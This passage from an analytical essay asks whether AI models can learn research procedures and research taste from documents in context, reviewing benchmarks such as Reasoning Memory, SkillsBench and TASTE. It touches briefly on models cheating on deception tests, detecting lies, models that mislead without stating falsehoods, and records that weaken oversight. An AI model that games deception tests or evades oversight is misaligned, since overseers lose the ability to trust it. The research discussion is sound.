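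The tests measured knowledge but not the ability to plan or carry out work in the field. A model could do well by finding a statement in the text and matching it to the question. The result is therefore strong evidence that context can replace missing facts, a point already conceded in P3, but it is little evidence about skill.

A model's ability to learn an omitted subject from documents is a weakness for the developers of a biology filter, because a user with the right documents can get round it, but it could be an advantage for alignment research. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes leaving papers on alignment and machine learning out of training. A model that had never read how researchers design tests for deception would find it harder to cheat on one, and a model that knew little machine learning would be less able to help build a dangerous successor. The objection,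 raised by the *Alignment Pretraining* researcher, is that automated alignment research would suffer.

A defender of filtering can reply that a trusted team could load the papers into the model's context for a single project, while everyone else used the model without them. This would bring back some of the risk during that project, because the model would have information about how the tests work.

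This would probably work less well the more the developer removes. A model trained without alignment papers would still have learned machine learning, statistics and philosophy. It would be in roughly the same position as Gemini, which had not been trained on Kalamang but had translated many other languages. If the developer also removed machine learning, the papers would be full of methods and terms missing from the model's training, and its position would be closer to talkie's with Python. The papers alone might then not be enough, and the team would have to add textbooks and worked examples. So leaving out only the alignment papers should harm research less, but it also removes less of the dangerous knowledge.

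Nobody has run the experiment that would test the reply directly. A developer would train two capable models on the same data, except that for one model, alignment research would be replaced with an equal amount of other text. Each model would then attempt research tasks with and without the omitted papers in its context. The tasks would have to go beyond questions about the papers' contents. For example, the models might look for an unreported flaw in an experiment, or choose between several proposed studies whose unpublished results the examiners already know.

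The most informative number would be the share of the loss that reading recovers. Suppose the filtered model scores 30 without the papers and 50 with them, while the unfiltered model scores 55 with them. Reading has recovered 20 of the 25 points, or 80%. If the share were high for questions of fact but low for finding flaws and choosing studies, that would fit P3's prediction. If it were high for both, the filtered model either learned the skills from the papers or already had them from other fields. To find out which, the researchers could give it a plain summary of the papers' findings instead. If it did just as well with the summary, the papers had mainly supplied facts.

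The filter would also have to catch blog posts, code and summaries of the missing papers, and talkie's knowledge of the Second World War shows how easily such material gets through. Tice and colleagues built a filter of this kind but did not test their models' research skill. Models of that size might be too weak to do useful research even with the papers, so a convincing test would probably need a training run that only a large developer can afford.

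## Giving a model procedures to read instead of facts

Most retrieval systems search web pages, articles or papers, which contain far more facts than methods. If a model gains only facts from such a system, the cause may be the choice of documents and not a limit on what it can learn by reading. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) built a library of procedures. Their system, Reasoning Memory, puts these procedures into the model's context, whereas Ruis and colleagues had traced a model's methods back to its training documents.

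### Thirty-two million short methods

The raw material was a public collection of solution traces from the chip company Nvidia, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 works through problems in mathematics, science and programming. The traces are long and full of false starts and arithmetic that no other problem needs. Wu and colleagues turned them into a library in three steps:

1. They kept one trace for each of about 3.2 million questions, most of them in science.
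2. A second model, QwQ-32B, read each trace and listed the smaller questions that came up along the way, in general terms and without the original numbers. There were about ten per trace.
3. For each smaller question, QwQ-32B wrote a procedure of about 200 words for answering questions of that kind, without giving away the answer to the original problem.

This produced 32 million question-procedure pairs. One pair came from a puzzle about a museum that prints ticket codes in an unknown number base. The smaller question is how to convert a number from any base to decimal. The procedure is to number the digits' positions from the right, starting at 0, multiply each digit by the base raised to the power of its position, and add the results. For example, 25 in base 8 is 2 × 8 + 5 × 1 = 21. The entry ends with a reminder to check that every digit is smaller than the base.

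When a model starts on a new problem, the system begins the model's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about searching for a similar but more basic problem. The model completes the sentence with a search query, and a search program finds the stored questions closest to the query in meaning. The system then inserts a matching procedure into the reasoning, labelled as a hint, and the model continues from there.

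One problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, is to find the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model searched for the decimal value of 17 in base *b* and retrieved the entry from the museum puzzle. The procedure in that entry converts 17 to *b* + 7 and 97 to 9*b* + 7. The model has to work out the rest without the hint. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the number *b* + 7 must divide 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

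The system makes several attempts at each problem, using different procedures, and prefers the shorter ones because long reasoning is often a sign that the model got stuck. It scores each attempt as

score = (longest − length) / (longest − shortest)

If the attempts range from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, a 6,000-token attempt scores 0.75. The system sets aside any procedure whose attempts average 0.1 or less, then keeps the shortest remaining attempts. In the main setting, it makes up to eight attempts with three procedures and keeps four.

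### How much the procedures added

Wu and colleagues tested three models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights, on six sets of problems: three in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and two in programming. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% |
| Passages from CompactDS, a large collection of general documents | 43.7% |
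| Google search results | 51.1% |
| The openings of three similar solution traces | 44.4% |
| A summary of one similar trace | 45.1% |
| A general problem-solving template, from either of two small libraries | 46.3% or 46.8% |
| Nothing, but keeping the four shortest of eight attempts | 53.3% |
| Reasoning Memory | 58.0% |

Ordinary documents often lowered scores. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 58.6% on AIME 2025 without help and only 38.8% with passages from CompactDS. But with Google results it scored 76.7%, the same as with Reasoning Memory. The Google search excluded pages from after 2023, so the results could not have contained the answers. Documents can help a lot when the search finds the right ones.

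Part of Reasoning Memory's advantage comes from keeping the shorter attempts. Doing this without retrieval raised the average by 3.3 points, so the procedures account for about 4.7 of the 8 points gained. With 30 attempts per problem, adding procedures raised the score from 54.9% to 59.8%, a similar gain. The other retrieval methods in the table did not use this selection. When Wu and colleagues added this selection to Google search for Qwen3-32B on three of the tests, the average was 64.4%, compared with 65.4% for Reasoning Memory. The gap was wider for the two smaller models.

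In another check, the researchers let two models write a query but gave them an empty hint. Across two tests, the models averaged 51.6% with the empty hint and 58.4% with real procedures. The content of the hints therefore mattered, although most of the gap came from one model on a test of only 30 problems.

The documents were also less relevant to the problems, so none of this shows that procedures are more useful than facts. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write two short passages for every problem in three of the tests, one giving background facts and the other a general approach. Across six models, the facts raised scores by an average of 7.8 points and the approaches by 9.4. Part of this small difference may be due to the instructions, which required GPT-5.2 to write the approach as a hint for solving the problem but did not allow it to explain how the facts were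 connected to the question.

### Showing a fact in use

A library can also store a fact together with an example of its use. In *RAG+*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paired each item in collections of mathematical, legal and medical knowledge with at least one worked application. They mostly used real problems for mathematics, but had a language model write the applications for law and medicine, where they had too few real cases. Whenever the system retrieved an item, it retrieved the application too.

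In one mathematics problem, the model had to find a curve through four points. When it had only retrieved knowledge, it chose Lagrange interpolation and made mistakes in the long algebra. When it also had applications, it used Newton's method of divided differences, which starts by calculating the slopes between neighbouring points. All three slopes were −2, so the curve was a straight line, and the model got the right answer.

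In the legal test, models predicted the sentence in Chinese criminal cases. One model with 14 billion weights was right 74% of the time without help, 76.5% with applications alone, 78.5% with the statutes alone, and 82.5% with both. In the Kalamang experiment, by contrast, translated examples supplied nearly all the benefit of a grammar book. A translated example also shows what its words mean, but one ruling may not show the full range of punishments that a statute allows. Applications can therefore be useful alongside facts without replacing them.

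Applications helped in most of the comparisons. On the medical test, however, a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights scored 59.2% with facts alone and 57.6% with applications added.

### Written skills for agents

Developers already write procedures for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and editing files. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of job, often with scripts and reference material. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these files help on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Files written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

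The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most with specialised procedures that are rare in pretraining text. If so, that is good news for alignment research, but they inferred this from the kinds of task and did not measure what the models had trained on. Short and medium-length files raised success by about 20 points, while the longest raised it by only 0.7. Only five tasks had files that long, but the result fits the Kalamang finding that a few well-chosen examples can help more than a whole book.

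The files contain facts as well as procedures, so the gain does not come from procedures alone. Li and colleagues required each file to cover a whole class of problems and rejected files that gave away answers. But Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that many of the files fit their tasks too closely. For a task about finding days when rivers flooded, the three files contained the name of the data service to use, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

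In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 35.4% of tasks with no files and 51.2% with files written for the benchmark, but only 38.4% when it had to search a collection of 34,000 general files that did not include those. A team with a large library of research procedures could see a similarly small improvement if none of them closely fits the project.

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own files. One session of the model studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it, and a fresh session then tried to follow them. Success fell by 8 to 12 points compared with having no files, whereas files written by people raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same agents. The loss was much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, at 1.3 points according to *SoK* (2026).

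Poor instructions were only part of the problem. In 10 of the 12 runs the researchers examined, the agent never opened the files. In other cases, writing the file took effort away from the task. Some files did have poor instructions, though. For a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the human-written file included a second method for checking the result. The model's own file left that out, and its limits on what counted as plausible were too loose to catch a bad reading.

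Models write much better files after seeing how their instructions work in practice. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its file up to five times, with a program reporting whether each attempt had passed. GPT-5.5 solved 39 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks with no file, 35 with its first file and 59 after revisions. The comparison favours the revised files, because the agent got several attempts at each task and stopped at the first success. The files were also revised and tested on the same tasks, so the result does not show that they would help with new ones.

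Their method distinguishes between two reasons a file might fail, which are that an instruction is wrong or that the agent didn't follow it. In their example, an agent must total a set of orders in dollars. All the orders are in euros, so it decides that no conversion is needed. The instruction was right, but the agent did not see that it applied. The revised instruction is to convert the total even when every order is in the same currency. Ryle's student had the same problem with an argument. Here, one more sentence can solve it because the agent already knows how to convert currencies.

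A model also wrote the procedures in Reasoning Memory, but it worked from complete records of how another model had solved each problem. When Wu and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B, the model that wrote the procedures, with one a quarter of its size, the average score on three tests fell only from 44.9% to 44.8%. A detailed record of the work seems to matter more than the ability of the model that summarises it.

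### What published research leaves out

Research papers are a poor source of such records. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing turns a branching search into a linear story and leaves out failed experiments and rejected ideas. Papers also omit practical details. The researchers found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. Missing settings, such as the values that control how fast a model learns, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Someone who knows that a setting matters can state it in one sentence, as with the length of the lead in the TEA laser.

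One proposal is to publish research as a package that contains the reasoning, the code, the raw results and a map of everything the researchers tried. For each dead end, the map records the idea, how it failed and what was learned. AI agents correctly answered 93.7% of questions about a piece of research when they had these packages, compared with 72.4% when they had the paper and its code. Their success rate at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. On five open-ended research tasks, records of earlier failures helped agents make faster progress, but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything the earlier runs had not covered. A team that gives an agent a record of abandoned lie-detector studies would face the same risk, since an idea that failed on an older model might work on a newer one.

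Some research systems now keep such records automatically. *XScientist* (2026) describes one that stores failed and discarded branches for other agents to read. An agent that sees only the final success cannot tell whether an earlier agent changed the measure of success halfway through or dropped a comparison that went badly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may find these long records unreadable, which would make the research harder to oversee if people came to depend on the records.

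People in the alignment community have proposed recording human researchers too. The records could include document edit histories, reviewers' comments, screen recordings, meetings, and researchers' spoken explanations of their work. The aim was to train future models to do alignment research, but a team could also put transcripts into a model's context. Explaining the work aloud may not slow researchers much, as one estimate is that it adds 10% to 20% to the time the work takes. The main objections are that the recordings could leak sensitive research or private conversations, and that a reputation for constant surveillance might put people off joining the field.

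No public collection of this kind seems to have followed, but recording has become easier. Researchers who work with an AI agent now leave a written record of instructions, results and changes of direction. Liu, Pei and colleagues built a tool that extracts decisions, experiments and dead ends from this record after each session. It also marks which ideas came from the researcher and which from the AI.

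Such records capture only what someone typed or the agent did. If a researcher drops an idea after a conversation at lunch, the reason may never be recorded. It is also hard to know which recorded decisions were good. A mathematics trace ends in an answer that someone can check, and a program graded every attempt in the skill-file experiments. An alignment team, however, may not find out for years whether it was right to abandon an idea. If it turned its records into procedures before then, it could preserve bad habits along with good ones.

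### Teaching a procedure or recalling it

Written procedures might help a model by teaching it something new or by leading it to use a method it learned in training, much as examples in a prompt can select an existing skill. P3, the premise that a document in context cannot form a research skill, would be false in the first case but could still be true in the second.

Much of the evidence from Reasoning Memory fits the second explanation. Converting between number bases is school mathematics, and a model that can finish the AIME problem can almost certainly do it already. Wu and colleagues also found that models rarely copied a hint and usually worked out the steps themselves. In one successful example, 834 pupils make up two-thirds of a school, and the model has to find the total. The search returned a procedure for dividing 3.6 by 1.6, but the model did not use it and multiplied 834 by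 3/2. Procedures from programming traces also helped more with competition mathematics than procedures from mathematics traces did. Wu and colleagues suggest that programming traces contain general habits, such as splitting a problem into cases and checking the result.

One result is evidence against the idea that procedures work only as reminders. Wu and colleagues tried the system on a model that had probably already trained on versions of the same collection. Keeping the shorter attempts gave an average of 54.5% over three tests, and adding the procedures gave 54.6%. If procedures were only reminders, they should have worked well on this model, because it had probably already learned many of the methods. But training on the traces may also have taught it to use the methods without a reminder, and the researchers did not know exactly what its training had included.

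SkillsBench reports larger improvements. On a task about detecting intruders in a computer network, the average success rate rose from zero to 81.5% when agents had the skill files. A reminder seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, but facts could explain much of it, because agents also learned from the files where to find the right data and how to read its unusual format.

A direct test would give some models the full procedure and others only its name. If "convert to decimal" helped as much as the five written steps, the models would not be learning anything from the steps. The name alone should be useless if the procedure was invented after the models were trained. The derivatoid experiment came close to this second case, since Gemini could apply an invented procedure to new combinations after seeing a few examples in its context.

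Both explanations can also be true of the same document. A procedure may consist entirely of steps a model already knows, in an order it would not have chosen. The document then reminds the model of each step and teaches it the order. This is close to Pavese's account of skill as instructions made of steps a person or system can already carry out.

Someone could write a procedure of this kind for the fifty papers on lie detectors. The steps might be to find out who wrote the lies in each study, look for results on lies that nobody scripted, and check whether the detector responds to the topic instead of the deception. These steps are familiar from other sciences, and a model could probably follow them even if it had never read an alignment paper. It would be harder to explain how to choose which flaw to investigate.

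## Research taste, and whether it can be given in context

Choosing which flaw to investigate takes research taste, or judgement about what deserves effort. Researchers use it to pick problems and to decide whether an odd result is worth a week's work or a stalled project is worth another month. If there is any research skill that a model can't learn just by reading, it is most likely taste.

### What taste is and how people acquire it

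Suppose a researcher is considering comparing two lie detectors on a new set of lies. Domain knowledge covers how each detector works and what earlier tests found. Forecasting means predicting which detector will perform better, and predicting popularity means estimating how many people will cite the paper. Taste means deciding whether the comparison is worth three months of work. The other abilities inform that decision but don't settle it. A researcher who is nearly certain of the result has a good reason not to run the experiment, and a widely cited comparison may still teach readers little about deception.

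One experienced mentor of alignment researchers compares acquiring taste to training a neural network on very little data. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, and many experiments produce results within days, but learning whether a problem was worth choosing can take months or years. The result is also hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution. In this account, a mentor speeds up learning by supplying more data. The student predicts what the mentor will advise, hears the advice, and works out why the two differ. Published papers also supply some data.

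The same account divides taste into intuition, an understanding of the field's concepts, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to persist. Documents could plausibly convey the concepts and the important problems. It is less clear that they could convey intuition, because people build it up from many cases. The mentor warns that taste often transfers badly from other fields. This gives P4 some support, though it is only one person's experience. But if a mentor's corrections work as data, someone could write them down, and a model could read hundreds at once.

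### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton built *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgements about AI safety projects, which is the closest direct test of this idea. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as why a system that scores well on tests of its defences still falls to new attacks. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. A process built on the same model then wrote 80 proposals for each question and narrowed them down to three, leaving 135 in total.

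Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored each one from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To get clear cases, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals.

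The right answer for each pair is therefore one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92. Anthropic explains that tasks this hard to check have to be judged against human opinion, so the team looked for cases where people agree. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who set the answer. Their scores matched that person's choice 77% of the time.

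Of the nineteen models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so only Fable 5 is distinguishable from chance, and only barely. With nineteen models, one could well have reached 60% by luck. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is better evidence that it has some ability. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so later ones may do better.

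### What the rubric and the examples added

Baig and colleagues also varied what the models had in their context. One version of the test gave them no help. A second gave them the human raters' rubric, which describes the fellowship and explains what sort of proposal deserves a 5 or a 1. A third instead gave them examples from 30 of the questions, including all three proposals for each question and the researchers' scores, rankings and comments. A fourth gave them both the rubric and the examples. The examples and the test pairs always came from different questions.

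| Model | No help | Rubric only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric helped 15 of the 19 models, but on average it only moved them from just below chance to just above it. Adding examples to the rubric raised the scores of 12 models, lowered the scores of six, and left one unchanged. Kimi K3 got the highest score, 66%, with both the rubric and the examples. The figure usually given for the best model, Fable 5's 60%, comes from the version with the rubric alone.

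These differences are small. With the examples, Kimi K3 got about six more of the 92 pairs right, and Opus 5 got about nine fewer. The average gain could also easily be chance, because all the models answered the same questions. The examples may have helped a little, but the test is too small to show it.

The models also wrote about 100 words to justify each answer. With examples in their context, they often relied on what a particular researcher seemed to like. One model wrote that a researcher labelled R1 gave mostly 3s, marked down projects built on synthetic data, and had given a rare 4 to a security test on real software. It then chose the proposal that better fitted this pattern. Baig and colleagues consider this a crude heuristic and a sign that the models were not learning to judge proposals in general, so they left the examples out of the standard test.

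That may be too harsh on the models, because the instructions told them to predict a named researcher's judgement rather than give their own. Noticing that R1 dislikes synthetic data is a sensible way to do this. Instructions made a large difference elsewhere in the study. With the rubric, Opus 5 scored 51% when told to predict a researcher's judgement and 62% when told to give its own.

The examples were also of mixed quality. Some were judgements made before the discussions, and some were made with only medium confidence. The medium-confidence preferences matched other researchers' preferences less than half the time. A student whose mentors contradicted each other that often might also learn each mentor's habits. A fairer test of whether examples can teach taste would use only cases on which several researchers agreed, include their reasons, and ask the model for its own verdict.

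The models' clearest mistake was to break a rule in their context. Under the rubric, they were supposed to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question it was written for. With the questions visible, Fable 5 picked the right proposal 69% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 31% when both came from the same question. The models' justifications relied mainly on fit with the question in 42% of the same-question cases, compared with 5% of the others. Taking text out of a model's context can sometimes improve its judgement. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

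Baig and colleagues also asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers agreed fairly well with the researchers' preferences, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but the models' own preferences had almost nothing to do with novelty and mostly followed what they considered important. The models could apparently recognise a new idea but did not give novelty as much weight as the researchers did. An instruction in the context to give it more weight might partly fix this, but a fair test would need new pairs, because the problem was found using these 92.

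### How far the experts agree

Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and it rose further when they required a gap of two points. Discussion itself seems to have helped, because averaging two researchers' original scores did not improve agreement.

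In recordings of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements were over expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Another 21% were over how much weight to give importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. These are matters of taste, or close to it. But in 17% of the disagreements someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A model with the relevant papers in its context might avoid that last kind of mistake without having any taste.

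The filtering made the benchmark more reliable but removed the close calls, where a research team most needs good judgement. The experts' 77% also depends on which pairs the cap on repeated proposals removed, and other choices would have given anywhere from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remain, and on those the experts score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Nobody has carried out the projects, so a high score would show that a model agrees with researchers, not that it picks projects that succeed.

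### Training on thousands of judged cases

Researchers have had more success when they trained models on past judgements or results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. For example, a pair might be two methods of getting round a model's safety training, and the better method is the one that succeeds more often. They took ideas and results from conference papers and used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

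Their system also searched for earlier papers and put summaries of them in the context, so we can compare reading with training. In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 got 42% right with no papers, 39% with abstracts, and 53% with summaries of whole papers. The abstracts made it favour older ideas, and the fuller summaries reduced this bias. On the full test, with the summaries, GPT-4.1 scored 52% before fine-tuning and 77% after.

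An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the two ideas swapped places, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. Some of the improvement from the papers and from the training may therefore reflect greater consistency rather than better foresight.

Reading added about 11 points and training added another 25, but the two used different material. The papers contained findings about related methods, while the training data consisted of 6,000 comparisons with their outcomes. Wen and colleagues report no score for the fine-tuned model without retrieval, and no test with solved comparisons in the context. They showed that thousands of judged cases taught the model something that relevant papers did not, but it is still unknown whether the model had to be trained on those cases or could have learned the same thing by reading them in context.

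They also tested experts on 45 of the pairs, with five researchers voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The experts did no better than chance at forecasting results in their own area, which is a reason for caution about any benchmark that treats expert preference as the right answer. In a similar study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading ones, but the data covered only language processing, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the forecasts help anyone choose projects.

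Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions instead of experimental results. They reduced published articles to short pitches that kept the research question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. A model predicted which of four tiers of journal had published the work. Their first version, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, covered management and economics, and this one covers eight social sciences.

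In management, the best fine-tuned model had only 4 billion weights and was trained on 4,479 pitches. It placed 59% of 120 new pitches in the right tier, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Eleven leading models averaged 31%, even with written criteria for novelty and usefulness in their context. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members reached 42% by majority vote, excluding ties. Gong and colleagues conclude that a field's standards are tacit knowledge that written instructions cannot convey but a record of past decisions can.

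Their own results suggest that the leading models mainly lacked something simpler, knowledge of where the field draws the lines between tiers. When asked which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 84% after. Even without fine-tuning, then, the models could often tell the better idea from the worse one. But they were too generous when assigning tiers. Six of the eleven never put a single pitch in the lowest tier, which held a quarter of them. Stating that proportion in the context might have raised their scores.

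Gong and colleagues put no solved examples in the context because they thought examples would be misleading, since a pitch's tier also reflects things other than the idea, such as how well the article was written. But the training data had the same problem, and the models learned from it anyway. At around 200 tokens per pitch, all 4,479 would come to about 900,000 tokens and fit in a million-token context. Giving one model the pitches in context and training another on them would test P3 far more directly than any of these studies did. The model that reads them might still do worse, since in the experiment with the invented derivatoid, extra examples helped a fine-tuned model but made little difference in context.

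Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, worked on a much larger scale, with 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. One paper in each pair had received many more citations than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights rose from 70% to 83%, and it did equally well on papers published after the training period. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82% without this training. It may have learned some of the papers' reputations in pretraining, but its score suggests that a large model can already predict citations well.

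Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field. The alignment literature already contains thousands of documents, so it may be large enough for this kind of fine-tuning, if someone could label which projects were worth doing. The evidence on whether taste transfers between fields is mixed. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on management scored 55% in management and averaged only 38% in the other seven fields. But when Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-weight model on computer science alone, its score in physics rose from 64% to 71%. Some of what these models learn applies to many fields and some only to the field they were trained on, so P4 looks too strong as a general claim about taste.

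### Whether citations and journals measure taste

Citations depend on much more than the quality of an idea, including whether the topic is fashionable, the method is easy to reuse and the authors are well known. Gong and colleagues add that citations build up over years, so nobody could use them when deciding whether to pursue the idea. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model correctly picks a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its stated reason is that algorithms stay relevant for longer in a fast-moving field. That is a reasonable forecast of popularity, but it would be the same if the field already had too many papers on training algorithms.

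Tong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. The gains from training persisted when they compared papers linked to the same researcher, and when they matched papers closely by topic. Training a model on citations also improved its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers would score higher, from 77% to 89%. So it had learned something broader than how to predict citations, although reviewers and citing authors may share fashions.

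Journal decisions come closer to taste, because editors and reviewers make them without knowing how influential an article will become. But they see the finished article, with its methods and results, while Gong and colleagues' models saw only the idea. The models were also scored against the journal's tier rather than a verdict on the particular article. If some journals favour certain topics, a model could learn which topics go with which tier and score well without judging any idea. Gong and colleagues argue against this because models did badly without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could have taught them this pattern. When the pitches were shortened further, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55% to 49%, while a smaller model fell from 58% to 33%, so the smaller model had probably relied heavily on wording or detail.

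Standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 47% on the recent pitches and put about 50% too many of them in the top tier. A model trained on newer articles scored 58%. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may pick up journals' preference for modest extensions of existing work over new ideas. This would be a serious problem in alignment, where researchers still disagree about the basic approach.

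A biased judge does more damage once developers use it to train other models. Tong and colleagues rewarded a second model for proposing follow-up ideas that their citation judge preferred. Three leading language models then preferred its ideas to the original model's about 80% of the time, but nobody tested the ideas by running the experiments. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas already cluster around a few patterns and vary less than human papers. Rewarding models for proposing whatever a field tends to cite could reduce that variety further.

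*TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and two colleagues published in December 2025, shows how much the choice of papers matters. They ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gained citations over 15 months. Models then compared short descriptions of the papers' ideas, with the results removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told to predict citations, and longer descriptions hardly helped.

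GPT-5.4 scored 82% on Tong and colleagues' test, but that test was easier than *TastyBench*. Its pairs of papers had a large gap in citations, and the model read their abstracts, which usually state the results. The papers in *TastyBench* were all on one narrow topic, and the models had to judge the idea alone. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read a paper's full introduction and methods, which often contain clues to how well the work turned out, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one. Mahajan and colleagues themselves suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste.

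### Choosing the next step

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into smaller decisions, such as what to try when an experiment fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of these decisions. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

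The best model of November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of cases. By April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it in 64%. The company had chosen moments when the human got it wrong, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% on one and 20% on the other would win 42% overall. The judge was also a Claude model and might favour suggestions like its own, though its verdicts on the strong choices show that it did not always prefer a model's suggestion.

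The improvement between models is more informative than either score, because every model faced the same 129 moments. It is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can never acquire judgement, but it does not show where the judgement came from. Every model had the session's record in its context, and Anthropic did not test them without it. The newer model may have had better judgement in its weights, or it may have used the record better.

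Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and still scored barely above chance on safety proposals. The two results are compatible because the tasks have little in common. When a debugging session takes a wrong turn, someone has already set the goal, and the recorded error messages and failed attempts narrow down what to try. A two-paragraph proposal for a safety project contains no such clues. The project's value depends on how future AI systems will behave, and the experienced researchers disagreed about that too.

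Citation counts measure popularity by combining the decisions of many researchers, so individual quirks partly cancel out and leave patterns that a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of examples. In *TASTE*, one person's preference decides each answer, and a model has at most 90 rated proposals to learn from. Developers also have more training data for debugging than for choosing projects, because feedback on a debugging step comes much faster.

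A model could be good at most of the work on lie detectors and still choose the wrong study. It might spot that a detector fails because of mislabelled data, predict which of two detectors will perform better, and guess correctly which paper people will cite. But it could do all of this and not realize that the most important case to study is a model that misleads people without representing anything as false.

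A model wrote 40 proposals, and in December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered the two they thought best in the real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the people who ranked the entries. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, but the model had needed people to choose among its ideas, and they misjudged at least one.

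## Conceptual fluency and problem framing

A researcher has to know more about deception than its definition to notice that a model can mislead people without representing anything as false. A dictionary might define deception as deliberately causing someone to believe something false, which is easy to memorise. Conceptual fluency is the ability to use the concept correctly in cases the definition doesn't settle. Someone who is fluent can classify a new case, such as an estate agent who mentions only a house's good points. They can draw inferences, for instance that a deceiver usually has some idea of what the other person believes. They can also recognise that calling an honest mistake deceptive is a misuse, and that the concept doesn't apply to a thermometer that reads two degrees too high.

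### Learning a concept from solved problems

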